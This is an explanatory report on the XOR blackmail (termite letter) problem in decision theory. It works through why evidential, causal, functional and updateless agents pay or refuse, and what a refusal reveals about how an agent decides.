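# XOR blackmail as a test of how an agent decides: what refusing to pay does and does not show

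## What is the letter-and-termite problem, and which ways of deciding does it compare?

XOR blackmail is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person or a computer program) should choose when it cannot be sure what will result. Philosophers and computer scientists use the problem to compare rival theories of rational choice, because agents that follow different theories act differently in it. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or". An "exclusive or" statement is true when exactly one of its two parts is true.

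The usual version of the problem comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cause $1,000,000 in damage, and she has no way to check it. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, then drafts a letter telling her that she is reading it because either the house has no termites and she will pay the predictor $1,000, or the house has termites and she won't pay. The predictor works out what she would do on reading the letter, and sends it only if one of those descriptions is true. The question is whether she should pay once she receives the letter.

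### The sending rule

Stated exactly, the rule is this. The predictor sends the letter if and only if exactly one of the following statements is true:

- The house has termites.
- The owner will pay on receiving this letter.

The second statement is about what the owner would do if she received the letter. The predictor has to predict this before deciding whether to send it, so the statement is true or false even if she never receives one. An owner who would have paid but receives no letter keeps her $1,000.

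The house may or may not have termites, and the owner may or may not receive the letter, which makes four combinations. Nate Soares lists them in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a published exchange with an anonymous reader. If the predictor never errs, each kind of owner can be in only two of them.

| Situation | Owner who would pay | Owner who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
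| Termites, letter | Impossible | Possible |
| Termites, no letter | Possible | Impossible |
| No termites, letter | Possible | Impossible |
| No termites, no letter | Impossible | Possible |

The letter is good news for an owner who would pay, since she receives it only if her house has no termites, but it is a reliable warning of termites for an owner who would refuse. The owner's disposition does not affect whether the house has termites. As Soares explains, it determines only which combinations of letter and termites are consistent with the rule.

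Soares's correspondent found it "fishy" that an owner holding the letter seems able to choose whether her house has termites, because one of her two acts would contradict the set-up. Soares agreed that the set-up has inconsistent branches but denied that this makes it special. He argued that a deterministic agent will perform only one of its available acts, so whenever it considers the others, it is considering something that cannot happen. He added that the problem remains if the predictor is right only 99% of the time, and probably even at 51% if the termites cost enough more than the payment.

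To make comparisons easier, this report uses a "standard letter" with fixed assumptions: a demand for $1,000, termite damage of $1,000,000, a 10% prior chance of termites and, unless stated otherwise, an infallible and honest predictor. The two sums come from Yudkowsky and Soares, who assume an infallible predictor for simplicity and let dollars stand for how much the agent cares about each outcome. They don't specify the prior chance of termites. The 10% figure comes from *XOR Blackmail*, a set of lecture notes by Melas Kyriazi (2023) that uses smaller sums of money.

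Suppose 1,000 owners would all pay if they received the standard letter, and another 1,000 would all refuse. About 100 houses in each group have termites. Among the owners who would pay, about 900 receive letters, all for houses without termites, and the 100 or so with termites receive none. Among the owners who would refuse, about 100 receive letters, all for infested houses.

### Four ways of deciding

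Under each theory compared here, the agent chooses the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The theories differ over which probabilities to use, that is, over what the agent should imagine when it considers an act. In the formulas below, V is the value of the outcome, a is an act, x is what the agent has observed, and E is the expected value.

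**Evidential decision theory (EDT).** Choose the act with the best expected outcome conditional on performing it, given what has been observed:

E(V | a, x)

The vertical bar means "given that". An EDT agent treats its own act as evidence about the world and chooses the act it would be most pleased to learn it had performed.

**Causal decision theory (CDT).** Choose the act with the best expected causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause:

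E(V | do(a), x)

The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply it, the agent sets the act directly, recalculates everything the act causally affects, and leaves its other beliefs unchanged. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, say that both kinds of agent want the best distribution over outcomes, but the CDT agent wants it with things outside its control held fixed.

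The two formulas give different answers in Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle. An agent can take an opaque box B alone, or take both it and a transparent box A containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take B alone, and has left it empty otherwise. An EDT agent takes B alone because the expected payoff given that choice is $990,000, compared with $11,000 given taking both. A CDT agent takes both because the choice can't change what is in box B, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the chance that B is full. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that philosophers still disagree about which answer is right.

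**Functional decision theory (FDT).** Choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted:

E(V | do(F(x) = a))

Here F is the agent's decision procedure and F(x) is its output when the agent observes x. Yudkowsky and Soares write the procedure with the agent's beliefs as further inputs. They give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe adding the same two numbers. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they must show the same total. An accurate predictor is related to the agent in a similar way. When an FDT agent imagines deciding differently in Newcomb's problem, it imagines the prediction differing too, so it takes only box B.

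FDT, unlike EDT, ignores correlations that do not run through the decision procedure. For example, if two calculators both happen to be pink, repainting one does not change the other's color. In the termite problem, whether the letter is sent depends on the owner's decision procedure, but whether the house is infested does not. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out what depends on a decision procedure, so these dependencies have to be specified before their formula can be used. This is a serious gap in the theory, but it matters little here because the dependencies are given in the problem description.

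**Updateless decision theory (UDT).** Choose the policy that looks best before any observation, then act on it. In symbols, find the policy π with the highest

E(V | do(F = π))

and then perform π(x), the act which that policy assigns to the actual observation. Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009. The formula puts into symbols a procedure that Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe in words: go through the available policies, suppose in turn that the agent's algorithm yields each of them, and keep the one with the highest expected value. They face the same missing map and call the theory underspecified for that reason.

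### Updating and policies

A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation. In the termite problem, the agent observes either a letter or no letter, and a demand for money comes only with the letter. That leaves two policies worth comparing, "pay if the letter comes" and "refuse if the letter comes".

Updating means discarding the possibilities that the present observation rules out, then comparing acts using only those that remain. An owner who updates on the letter considers only the two rows of the table in which a letter arrives. EDT and CDT agents both do this, which is why x appears to the right of the bar in their formulas. Policy-level reasoning means choosing an act because it belongs to the best policy, counting situations in which the agent would not have made the present observation. An owner who reasons this way still weighs all four rows while she holds the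 letter, including the one in which she is disposed to pay, has termites, and receives no letter.

The two methods usually agree in everyday choices, but they disagree in a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. If an agent that updates sees both boxes full, it compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both, whether it follows EDT or CDT. The predictor foresees this, so agents of this kind almost always find box B empty. An agent that compares policies calculates an expected value of about $990,000 for leaving A behind and about $11,000 for taking both. It therefore leaves A behind, even though it can see the $1,000 it is giving up. Yudkowsky and Soares accept and defend this result, but many people regard it as a reason to doubt the whole approach.

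Soares's correspondent raised the same tension about the letter, suggesting that never paying is the best strategy at the outset but that paying is the best strategy once the letter has come. Soares rejected the second claim. In his version of the owner's reasoning, even after the letter arrives she weighs the possibilities that her house is infested or sound by their original probabilities, and he remarks that she is not updating on having received it.

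For the standard letter, FDT makes the same comparison as UDT, although its formula can include an observation. When the letter arrives, an FDT agent asks what its procedure should output for the input "letter", without first excluding the worlds in which no letter comes. Yudkowsky and Soares note that in their preferred formulation the agent chooses among whole policies, and that the difference between choosing a policy and choosing an output for one input matters only in certain problems with several agents.

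### Where the problem came from

Soares and Fallenstein described the first version, "Evidential Blackmail", in a 2014 technical report that later papers usually date to 2015. The agent is an artificial intelligence that plays the stock market. Rumours are circulating about the head of a company it has invested in, and it sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty has the agent's source code, can predict its responses perfectly, and has found out whether the scandal is real. The researcher sends a request for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The logic is the same as in the termite letter, but the researcher asks for two thirds of the possible loss, while the later predictor asks for a thousandth.

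Termites had replaced the scandal by April 2017, when MIRI quoted the new wording from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper by Ben Levinstein and Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares used nearly the same text later that year. All three wanted a case that counts against EDT. The traditional one imagines a lesion that causes both a liking for cigarettes and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent appears to give up smoking there for no benefit. Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence: an agent that notices its own craving already has evidence of the lesion, so smoking gives it no further evidence. Levinstein and Soares chose the letter because self-knowledge does not help the agent there. An EDT owner who knows her own mind perfectly still treats paying as a sign that the house is sound, so she pays.

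"Blackmail" may be the wrong word for what the predictor does, since the predictor neither brought the termites nor threatens to bring any, but the name is still used.

### From the act back to the reasoning

Yudkowsky and Soares give their agents Eve, Carl and Fiona the formulas for EDT, CDT and FDT, respectively, and derive that Eve pays while Carl and Fiona refuse. Someone who watches an unfamiliar person or program respond to the letter sees only whether it pays and has to infer how it decided.

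Among the four theories, payment points to EDT. A refusal is less informative because it fits the other three. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that Carl and Fiona refuse "for very different reasons". Carl updates on the letter and Fiona does not, but both keep their $1,000. An observer would see the same refusal from an owner who thought the letter was a hoax, or from one who makes it a rule never to pay people who send such demands.

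## Why does an evidential agent pay?

An owner who follows EDT compares paying with refusing after she has received the letter, and she treats each act as further evidence about whether she has termites. In Yudkowsky and Soares's analysis, their evidential agent, Eve, assigns termites a probability of 0 if she assumes that she pays and 1 if she assumes that she refuses. She would much rather pay and have no termites than refuse and have them, so she pays.

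### The calculation

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same two figures for the standard letter. An owner who would pay always receives the letter if her house is sound and never if it is infested, and the reverse holds for one who would refuse. So, with the 10% prior chance of termites:

P(termites | letter, pay) = (0.1 × 0) / (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0

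P(termites | letter, refuse) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0) = 1

The expected loss is $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses.

The owner would make the same comparison at any prior chance of termites above 0 and below 1, not just 10%, and would pay any demand smaller than the damage. This is why the agent in Evidential Blackmail, the earlier stock-market version, pays $100 million even though its expected loss before the message came was only $600,000.

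The predictor does not have to be perfect either. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a trivial exercise to substitute a fallible one. The table shows the result for the standard letter, assuming that the predictor is equally good at predicting payments and refusals and is wrong no more often about infested houses than about sound ones.

| Predictor's accuracy | Chance of termites if she pays | Chance of termites if she refuses | Expected loss if she pays | Expected loss if she refuses |
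|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 91.7% | about $2,100 | about $916,700 |
| 51% | 9.6% | 10.4% | about $97,500 | about $103,700 |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | $101,000 | $100,000 |

At 50% accuracy the predictor is guessing, so the letter carries no information and the owner keeps her money. She starts to pay once the accuracy passes roughly 50.14%. The payment is so small compared with the damage that a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of termites justifies it.

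The predictor can therefore reliably make money from EDT owners. In *Termite dilemma*, a short entry on the online forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky imagines the predictor finding all the EDT owners in town who can afford $1,000, checking that they have no termites, and writing to each of them. The letters are true because these owners have no termites and pay.

### The tickle defence and ratification

Defenders of EDT had answers to this kind of objection long before XOR blackmail was proposed. One is the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells used to argue that an EDT agent aware of its own craving can smoke.

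Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this works for smoking. They also argue in EDT's favour that smoking could not correlate with the lesion in a population of EDT agents who all abstained, so the case requires Eve to have false beliefs about agents like herself. They recommend that philosophers stop using the case.

The letter does not have this fault, because owners like Eve who receive it do have sound houses, as she believes. There is also no craving for her to notice. The connection between payment and termites comes entirely from the sending rule, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she pays "even if she has perfect self-knowledge".

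The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made a related proposal, ratification, under which an agent should choose only an act that it would still choose once it was sure of choosing it. In the smoking case, an agent that is sure it will abstain infers that it probably has no lesion. It then sees no reason not to smoke, so abstaining fails the test.

Paying the predictor passes this test. If Eve is sure that she will pay, she infers that her house is sound. She still prefers to pay, because the predictor does not make mistakes and refusing would therefore mean that she has termites. If she is nearly sure that she will refuse, she believes that she has termites. But paying would mean that she has none, so she changes her mind.

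Casper's (2020) survey of possible weaknesses in the reasoning of advanced AI systems, *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, attributes both failures to the perfect correlation between act and outcome. Casper illustrates this with a modified smoking case, in which an honest and all-knowing predictor tells the agent that either it has the lesion and will smoke, or it has no lesion and will not smoke. An EDT agent then abstains no matter how well it knows its own cravings, and it would ratify that choice.

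Some philosophers reject ratification for reasons unrelated to the letter. Isaacs and Levinstein object that it sometimes forbids every available act. The wider project of bringing EDT into line with CDT continues, however. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, reports arguments that the older attempts failed, but also describes a newer theory by Simon Huttegger, in which deliberation brings EDT and CDT into agreement. If that agreement extends to the letter, an evidential agent who deliberates as Huttegger describes refuses to pay.

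### When an evidential agent refuses

Even under the plain formula, an EDT agent refuses in two situations. Both depend on what it expects itself to do.

In the first, the owner assigns a probability of exactly zero to paying. EDT evaluates paying by assuming that she pays, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares deal with this by leaving such an act out of the comparison. Refusing is the only remaining option, so she refuses without comparing it with anything. The same problem can lead to a bad choice in other cases. An EDT agent that is certain it will take a $1 bill takes it, even when a $100 bill is on offer, because it cannot evaluate the alternative.

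Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this rescues evidential decision theory, because somebody would first have to work out that refusing is best and then convince the agent that it was bound to refuse. They cite the philosopher James Joyce's objection that a theory that needs this kind of help can't be the right account of rational choice. In *EDT vs CDT 2*, a follow-up to his own argument for EDT, Christiano (2018) also treats the problem of conditioning on impossible events as an important point in CDT's favour.

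The result is different if the owner thinks there is even one chance in a billion that she will pay. An infallible predictor would foresee that payment too, so her paying would still prove that the house is sound. EDT therefore still favours paying, and her confidence that she will refuse turns out to be misplaced.

The second situation requires a predictor that can miss something. It resembles another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, the Cosmic Ray Problem. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would have done, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. Suppose Eve believes that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray had hit her and that she would lose $900 overall, so she takes the $1. Her belief is correct only because she acts on it.

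Now suppose an owner is nearly sure that she will refuse the letter, and thinks she could pay only through a slip that the predictor would not foresee. The predictor expects her to refuse and therefore writes to her only if she has termites, so paying no longer indicates a sound house. She would lose $1,001,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing. EDT therefore tells her to refuse, by the same kind of reasoning that costs Eve $99 with the two bills.

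The exception is narrow. Suppose the predictor is always right about refusals but foresees only one in a thousand of her payments. If she pays after receiving the letter, the chance of termites is about 99.1%, compared with 100% if she refuses. Her expected loss from paying is about $992,000, which is less than $1,000,000, so she pays. She refuses only if the predictor foresees fewer than about one in 9,000 of her payments.

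The ratification defence also works again if the predictor foresees what the owner decides but not whether she carries it out. If she is sure she has decided to pay, she can infer from the letter that her house is sound. Failing to pay would then save her $1,000, so the decision to pay fails the ratification test. A decision to refuse passes, because a last-minute payment would cost $1,000 and leave the termites where they are. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument against the two defences therefore needs a predictor that foresees the act itself, including any slip. The standard problem includes such a predictor, but an observer dealing with a real agent would have to find out whether the agent believed the predictor could foresee slips.

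### Is paying a way of managing the news?

The best-known complaint about EDT comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote in 1981 that it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" and "commends the ostrich as rational". An owner who pays the predictor appears to be doing this. She gives up $1,000 for a reassuring belief about her house, but her payment changes nothing in the house. Soares and Fallenstein make the same criticism of EDT using their own version of the problem, in which paying has no influence on whether there is a scandal.

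Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right about EDT but chose the wrong evidence. Lewis was writing about Newcomb's problem, where philosophers still disagree about the answer and FDT agents also take only box B, for reasons unrelated to good news. Isaacs and Levinstein think the termite letter supports his charge better because CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but they prefer their own case about a prisoner and a warning light.

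Someone might side with EDT on the grounds that a person who wants to know how well off she will be after an act should consider only the worlds in which she performs it. In the worlds where an owner receives the letter and pays, there are no termites. The evidentialist can add that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay actually lose $1,000 each, while those who refuse lose $1,000,000 each.

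Critics accept these figures but object to the comparison. The letter reaches only payers with sound houses and refusers with infested ones, so the two groups differ before anyone pays. When owners who receive no letter are also counted, infestation is equally common among payers and refusers, and the payers are the poorer group. This makes the letter more awkward for EDT than Newcomb's problem, where agents who take only box B come out richer even when everyone is counted. An EDT owner would also choose differently before the letter arrives. She would make a binding promise to refuse if she could, because at that point the promise is no evidence about termites and saves her $1,000 in nine cases out of ten.

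Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, disputes the comparison with the ostrich. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, he distinguishes several meanings of the charge, some of which apply to every standard theory and others not even to EDT. He would reserve the term for a theory that recommends tampering with one's own beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and EDT does not recommend that. This is a reasonable defence of the paying owner's beliefs, since she correctly thinks her house is sound. It is a weaker defence of her decision to pay, because the house was just as sound before she paid. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed about the pill but maintain that EDT goes wrong by giving weight to news that an act does not bring about.

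Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, considers instead whether the owner can tell that she isn't a simulation. If the predictor makes its prediction by simulating her, the simulated owner must be unable to tell that she is simulated, or the prediction would fail. Any owner who reads the letter must then allow that she may be the simulated one. Treutlein argues that this uncertainty makes agents reason in a "more updateless" way.

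Whether Treutlein's point stops an EDT owner from paying depends on how she assigns probabilities. Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation in which she reads the letter, and both versions of her care only about the real owner's money. Some version of her then reads a letter whether or not the house is infested. If she takes her evidence to be only that some version of her reads a letter, the chance of termites stays at 10% whatever she does, and she has no reason to pay. If she instead gives a possibility twice the weight when two versions of her read a letter in it, the chance of termites is about 5% if she pays and about 18% if she refuses, so she pays. Treutlein's point does not apply if the predictor works without simulating her, for example by using records of how similar people have behaved.

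A commenter on the LessWrong page for the same essay, *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail problem*, defends EDT more bluntly. They argue that blackmail is a form of attack and that an attacker could single out the followers of any theory, so losing money to one does not show that EDT is bad. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem is unfair if it punishes agents for the theory they follow. But the termite predictor selects people by whether they will pay, not by their theory, and an EDT agent that could be relied on to refuse would lose nothing to it.

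### What a payment shows

A payment is evidence of EDT only if the agent understands the sending rule, trusts the predictor and wants only to limit its losses. An observer usually can't assume all of this, and people may pay for other reasons.

One possible reason for paying is the belief that payment removes the termites. A hurried reader could take the letter for an offer of treatment or a threat to bring in more insects. Someone who believes this may be reasoning causally but be mistaken about what the money does. Even a small mistake of this kind can make a CDT owner pay. If she expects to refuse, she is already sure, on reading the letter, that she has termites. If she also thinks there is even a 1 in 500 chance that paying would get rid of them, payment reduces her expected damage by $2,000 and costs her $1,000, so she pays.

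Another possible reason for paying is plain compliance. A person or a program may pay because a letter asked for money, without considering termites or predictions. Others pay because giving in has worked for them before. The LessWrong commenter mentions victims of ransomware, software that locks a computer's files until the owner pays, who gave in and thought themselves better off for it. Paying is sensible when it ends the harm, but a habit formed in such cases could carry over to a letter where paying has no effect on the harm.

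Raising the price helps to identify mere compliance, since an EDT owner would still pay if the demand were $900,000 and someone who was only being obliging probably would not. It is less useful for detecting a belief that paying gets rid of termites, because an owner who was confident that payment would save her $1,000,000 would also pay $900,000. An observer can detect that belief by asking the owner, after she has paid, whether the house had termites the day before. An EDT owner will say that it did not, while an owner who thinks she has paid for a cure will say that it probably did.

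## Why do causal, functional and updateless agents refuse, and are their reasons the same?

An owner who follows CDT, FDT or UDT refuses the standard letter because she assigns termites the same chance whether she pays or refuses. But a CDT owner treats the letter's arrival as a settled fact, like the state of her house, while FDT and UDT owners treat it as depending on how they decide.

### Causal decision theory

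In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares draw a causal graph of the problem, with arrows running from causes to effects. The termites and the owner's predisposition both affect whether the predictor sends the letter. Her predisposition also affects her act, and her act and the termites together determine how much she loses. No arrow runs from her act to the termites or the letter, so when a CDT owner imagines paying, she changes only her act and the amount she loses.

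Let q be the chance of termites once the letter has arrived. Her expected losses are:

Pay: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Refuse: q × $1,000,000

The value of q depends on how likely she thought she was to pay before the letter came. If she was certain that she would refuse, the letter proves that she has termites and q is 1. If she thought she was equally likely to pay or refuse, the letter is no evidence either way and q stays at 10%. If she was certain that she would pay, q is 0. Refusing is $1,000 cheaper in every case, so even an owner who felt sure that she would pay, and therefore that her house was sound, would refuse.

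CDT's recommendation sometimes depends on what the agent expects to do. In Death in Damascus, the puzzle behind the paper's title, a man must choose between two cities, knowing that Death has already predicted his choice and will be waiting there. The more he expects to choose one city, the more CDT favours the other. With the letter, CDT recommends refusing whatever the owner believes about herself. She can foresee that she will refuse, so she concludes on reading the letter that she has termites, and she still refuses.

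CDT owners also refuse at every level of predictor accuracy, because a less accurate predictor changes q, which appears in both sums. EDT owners, by contrast, stop paying when the predictor is close to guessing.

Philosophers have proposed several versions of CDT, and the result holds for every version in which the termites do not depend on the act. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they use their graphs only to show which things are independent of which. Soares and Fallenstein reached the same result for the stock-market problem with their own graph, although they doubt that CDT can always treat an act as a single point in a graph, since a real agent's act arises from many transistors or neurons.

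### Functional and updateless decision theory

An FDT owner imagines a change further back than her act. In the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares give Fiona, their FDT agent, she sets the output of her decision procedure for the input "letter". This changes what she would do with a letter and how likely she is to receive one, but not the chance of termites. If no letter comes, her act depends instead on the output for the input "no letter", and nobody asks her for money.

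Suppose her procedure's output is "pay". In the 10% of cases with termites, the predictor sends no letter and she loses $1,000,000. In the other 90% she receives the letter and pays. Her expected loss is:

0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900

If the output is "refuse", she receives the letter only when she has termites, and she loses nothing when the house is sound:

0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $0 = $100,000

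A UDT owner arrives at the same two figures by comparing the policies before any letter arrives. The $900 difference is the $1,000 demand multiplied by the 90% chance that the house is sound. The termite damage appears in both totals and cancels out, so refusing is the better policy however large the damage is, as long as there is some chance that the house is sound. In the stock-market version, a policy of paying costs the agent an expected $100.2 million, compared with $600,000 for refusing.

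If the predictor is fallible, a policy of paying still costs more than refusing, but the gap is smaller. The average difference is $892 at 99% accuracy and $508 at 51%, because owners who would pay receive fewer letters as accuracy falls.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* slightly overstates the expected loss from paying. Levinstein and Soares charge the owner $1,000 whenever her procedure's output is "pay", even if she has termites. In that case an infallible predictor sends her no letter, so she has nothing to pay. With the standard numbers, their formula gives $101,000 instead of the correct $100,900. Refusing is still the better policy, but the correction weakens their claim that it is better whether or not the house has termites. An owner with termites loses exactly $1,000,000 under either policy, so refusing is better only when the house is sound.

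The FDT owner's reason for refusing has an odd feature. She refuses while holding a letter, which reaches her only if she has termites, yet her refusal saves money only in sound houses, where no letter comes. In the exchange that MIRI published, Soares explains how refusing saves money there. To decide whether to write to the owner of a sound house, the predictor has to imagine her reading the letter there. If she would refuse, the letter would be false, so an honest predictor cannot send it. Levinstein compares this to backward induction in game theory, where players work out what they would do at late stages of a game that they would never reach if everyone played rationally.

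The dollar totals leave out another benefit of refusing. *Termite dilemma* points out that a refuser who receives the letter gets a valuable free warning about her house. Yudkowsky suggests there that a greedy predictor might write to refusers to build up its credibility with EDT owners, who do pay. CDT owners also refuse, so the letter gives them the same warning.

### What Carl and Fiona say would have happened

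To show the difference, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that Carl, their CDT agent, and Fiona both have termites, have received the letter and have refused to pay. They then ask what would have happened if the two agents had paid.

Carl reasons that if he had paid, he would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have lost another $1,000, for a total loss of $1,001,000. This would mean the predictor had made a mistake, even though the problem says it never does. Fiona reasons that if she had paid, the predictor would have foreseen it and would not have sent her the letter. She would still have had termites and lost $1,000,000. Only Eve, the EDT agent, imagines a house without termites when she considers paying.

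Carl and Fiona hold similar beliefs about the actual world. Carl knows that the predictor does not err, and he imagines an error only because he compares acts by changing the act and holding the past fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as the flaw that costs CDT agents money in Newcomb's problem. A defender of CDT can reply that the letter has already arrived, and that a sensible comparison of acts should hold that fact fixed. Fiona's reasoning is also strange, because she imagines a world in which nobody sent the letter she is holding.

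The letter cannot settle this dispute, because both ways of imagining a payment lead to refusal. Isaacs and Levinstein explain why FDT and CDT can agree. The two theories use the same formula for expected value but differ on what the agent can influence. They disagree about whether the agent can influence the letter, but both treat the termites as beyond the agent's influence.

Carl and Fiona even disagree about how much a refusal is worth. Carl puts it at $1,000, the sum he would otherwise hand over, and Fiona at $900, the average saving across all the cases she considers. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often claim one theory outperforms another without saying what they are measuring. He lists XOR blackmail among the problems on which they have no consensus, and proposes to judge a theory by what would happen if everyone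 in a population had to follow it. By that measure, CDT, FDT and UDT tie on the standard letter. Owners who followed any of them would lose $100,000 each on average, and owners who followed EDT would lose $100,900.

### An evidential agent that chooses a policy

An agent can also refuse while using EDT's formula. Melas Kyriazi works through this case with termite damage of 100 and a demand of 10. The owner chooses a policy before she knows whether a letter will come. She starts out thinking each policy equally likely, so she can condition on either. Her expected loss is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 if her policy is to pay and 0.1 × 100 = 10 if it is to refuse, so she refuses.

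Once she learns of the letter from the notes, she makes the usual EDT comparison between losing 10 and losing 100, and she pays. She conditions on her own choice both times, and only her information about the letter has changed.

The verdict changes because of collider bias, which makes two unrelated causes correlated when one looks only at cases where their common effect occurred. Here the causes are the owner's policy and the termites, and the effect is the letter. If the owner chooses before the letter comes, the two causes are uncorrelated. Choosing to pay is then no evidence that the house is free of termites, so she has no reason to do it.

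With the standard numbers, the evidential owner expects to lose $100,900 with a policy of paying and $100,000 with a policy of refusing, the same as a UDT owner. The only difference is that the UDT owner supposes she sets the policy, while the evidential owner supposes she learns that she has it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar evidential version of FDT, which would condition on the procedure's output. They don't use it because nobody has yet defined probabilities conditional on a false statement about what a procedure outputs.

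Evidential agents may have good reason to become updateless. *Naturalized induction*, a post on the Alignment Forum by a defender of EDT, says that EDT recommends that agents immediately modify themselves to be updateless. An EDT owner who did so last year would refuse to pay when the letter arrived today, but one who waited until the letter came would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares object that binding oneself in advance takes foresight and can be expensive, and that a good theory should not need it.

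The philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed cohesive decision theory in 2010. As Isaacs and Levinstein summarise it, an agent should do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do at the beginning of its life, before anyone had made predictions about it. The agent need not have actually bound itself. An owner who follows this theory refuses to pay, since a promise to refuse would have saved her an expected $900.

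The evidential owner's refusal depends on an assumption that the others do not need, namely that her policy is no evidence about termites. Suppose people who would pay tend to be cautious and look after their houses, so that termites are slightly rarer among them. If their chance of termites is 9.9% and that of refusers is 10%, an evidential owner prefers the policy of paying, even before any letter comes. CDT, FDT and UDT owners still refuse, because paying does not make anyone look after their house better. The tickle defence might restore the evidential owner's refusal, because if she already knows how cautious she is, her policy gives her no further evidence about her house.

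### An agent that updates and tracks logical dependence

*Termite dilemma* describes FDT agents as roughly sharing Fiona's view that the prediction depends on her decision procedure, but updating on the letter as Carl does. They infer from the letter that they must already have termites, and reason that being the kind of agent that predictably pays would not change this. Soares's owner, by contrast, does not update on the letter.

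These accounts are compatible if the FDT owner believes she has termites but sets that belief aside when she compares her options. Yudkowsky and Soares do separate an agent's beliefs from the hypothetical situations it uses to decide. But *Termite dilemma* gives the belief as part of the reason for refusing, and someone could build an agent that reasoned that way.

Whether such an agent refuses depends on what it holds fixed. Suppose the owner expected to refuse, so the letter has convinced her that she has termites. She then imagines each output of her decision procedure in turn.

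| What she holds fixed | Expected loss if output is "pay" | Expected loss if output is "refuse" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The termites and the letter | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | Refuses |
| The termites only | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Indifferent |
| The letter only | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pays |

If the owner holds both the termites and the letter fixed, paying wastes $1,000, and Levinstein and Soares's formula, which always subtracts the payment, is correct for her. But she is then imagining that she pays after receiving a letter the predictor would never have sent to a payer with termites. She is no longer tracking how the prediction depends on her procedure, and is reasoning like Carl.

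An owner who holds only the termites fixed lets the letter's arrival vary with her procedure's output. She is certain that she has termites, so if the output had been "pay", no letter would have come and she would have paid nothing. Neither output is therefore better for her. If she instead left some chance that the house is sound, refusing would be better by $1,000 multiplied by that chance. An agent of this kind can therefore refuse without being updateless, but its reason for refusing gets weaker as it becomes surer of the termites.

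The owner who holds fixed only the letter's arrival reasons like Soares's correspondent, who argued that paying is best once the letter has come. Soares replied that paying has no effect on the termites, and this is sound if the aim is to track what depends on the decision procedure. In her reasoning, the termites vary with the procedure's output only because she excludes every case in which no letter arrives. She is using that output as evidence about her house, just as Eve uses her act.

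A supporter of FDT could object that none of these owners follows it, because Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT agents as not conditioning on what they observe. By that definition, an updating agent that tracks logical dependence follows some other theory, but it can still refuse to pay.

Among agents that understand and believe the letter, those that pay both update on it and treat their own choice as evidence about the termites. An agent that does only one of these refuses. Carl updates and still refuses, so a refusal does not prove that an agent is updateless. Nor does it prove that an agent has rejected evidential reasoning, since Melas Kyriazi's owner refuses when she uses EDT's formula to choose her policy in advance.

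## How much does a single refusal reveal about the way an agent decides?

A refusal can make some explanations of an owner's behaviour more likely without proving any of them. How much more likely depends on how probable the refusal would be under each explanation. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if another is true. *Likelihood ratio*, an online explainer, uses a murder mystery as an example. If Professor Plum would have used a knife 25% of the time and Mrs White only 5%, finding that the killer used a knife gives a ratio of 5 in Plum's favour. An investigator multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio, so if the two seemed equally likely to be guilty before, Plum is now five times as likely as White.

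According to the law of likelihood, evidence supports one hypothesis over an incompatible one exactly when the first makes the evidence more probable than the second does (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*). Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so if two kinds of owner are equally likely to refuse, a refusal favours neither, whether that likelihood is 95% or 60%.

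### A worked example

Suppose an observer considers five explanations of how an owner responds to the standard letter. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

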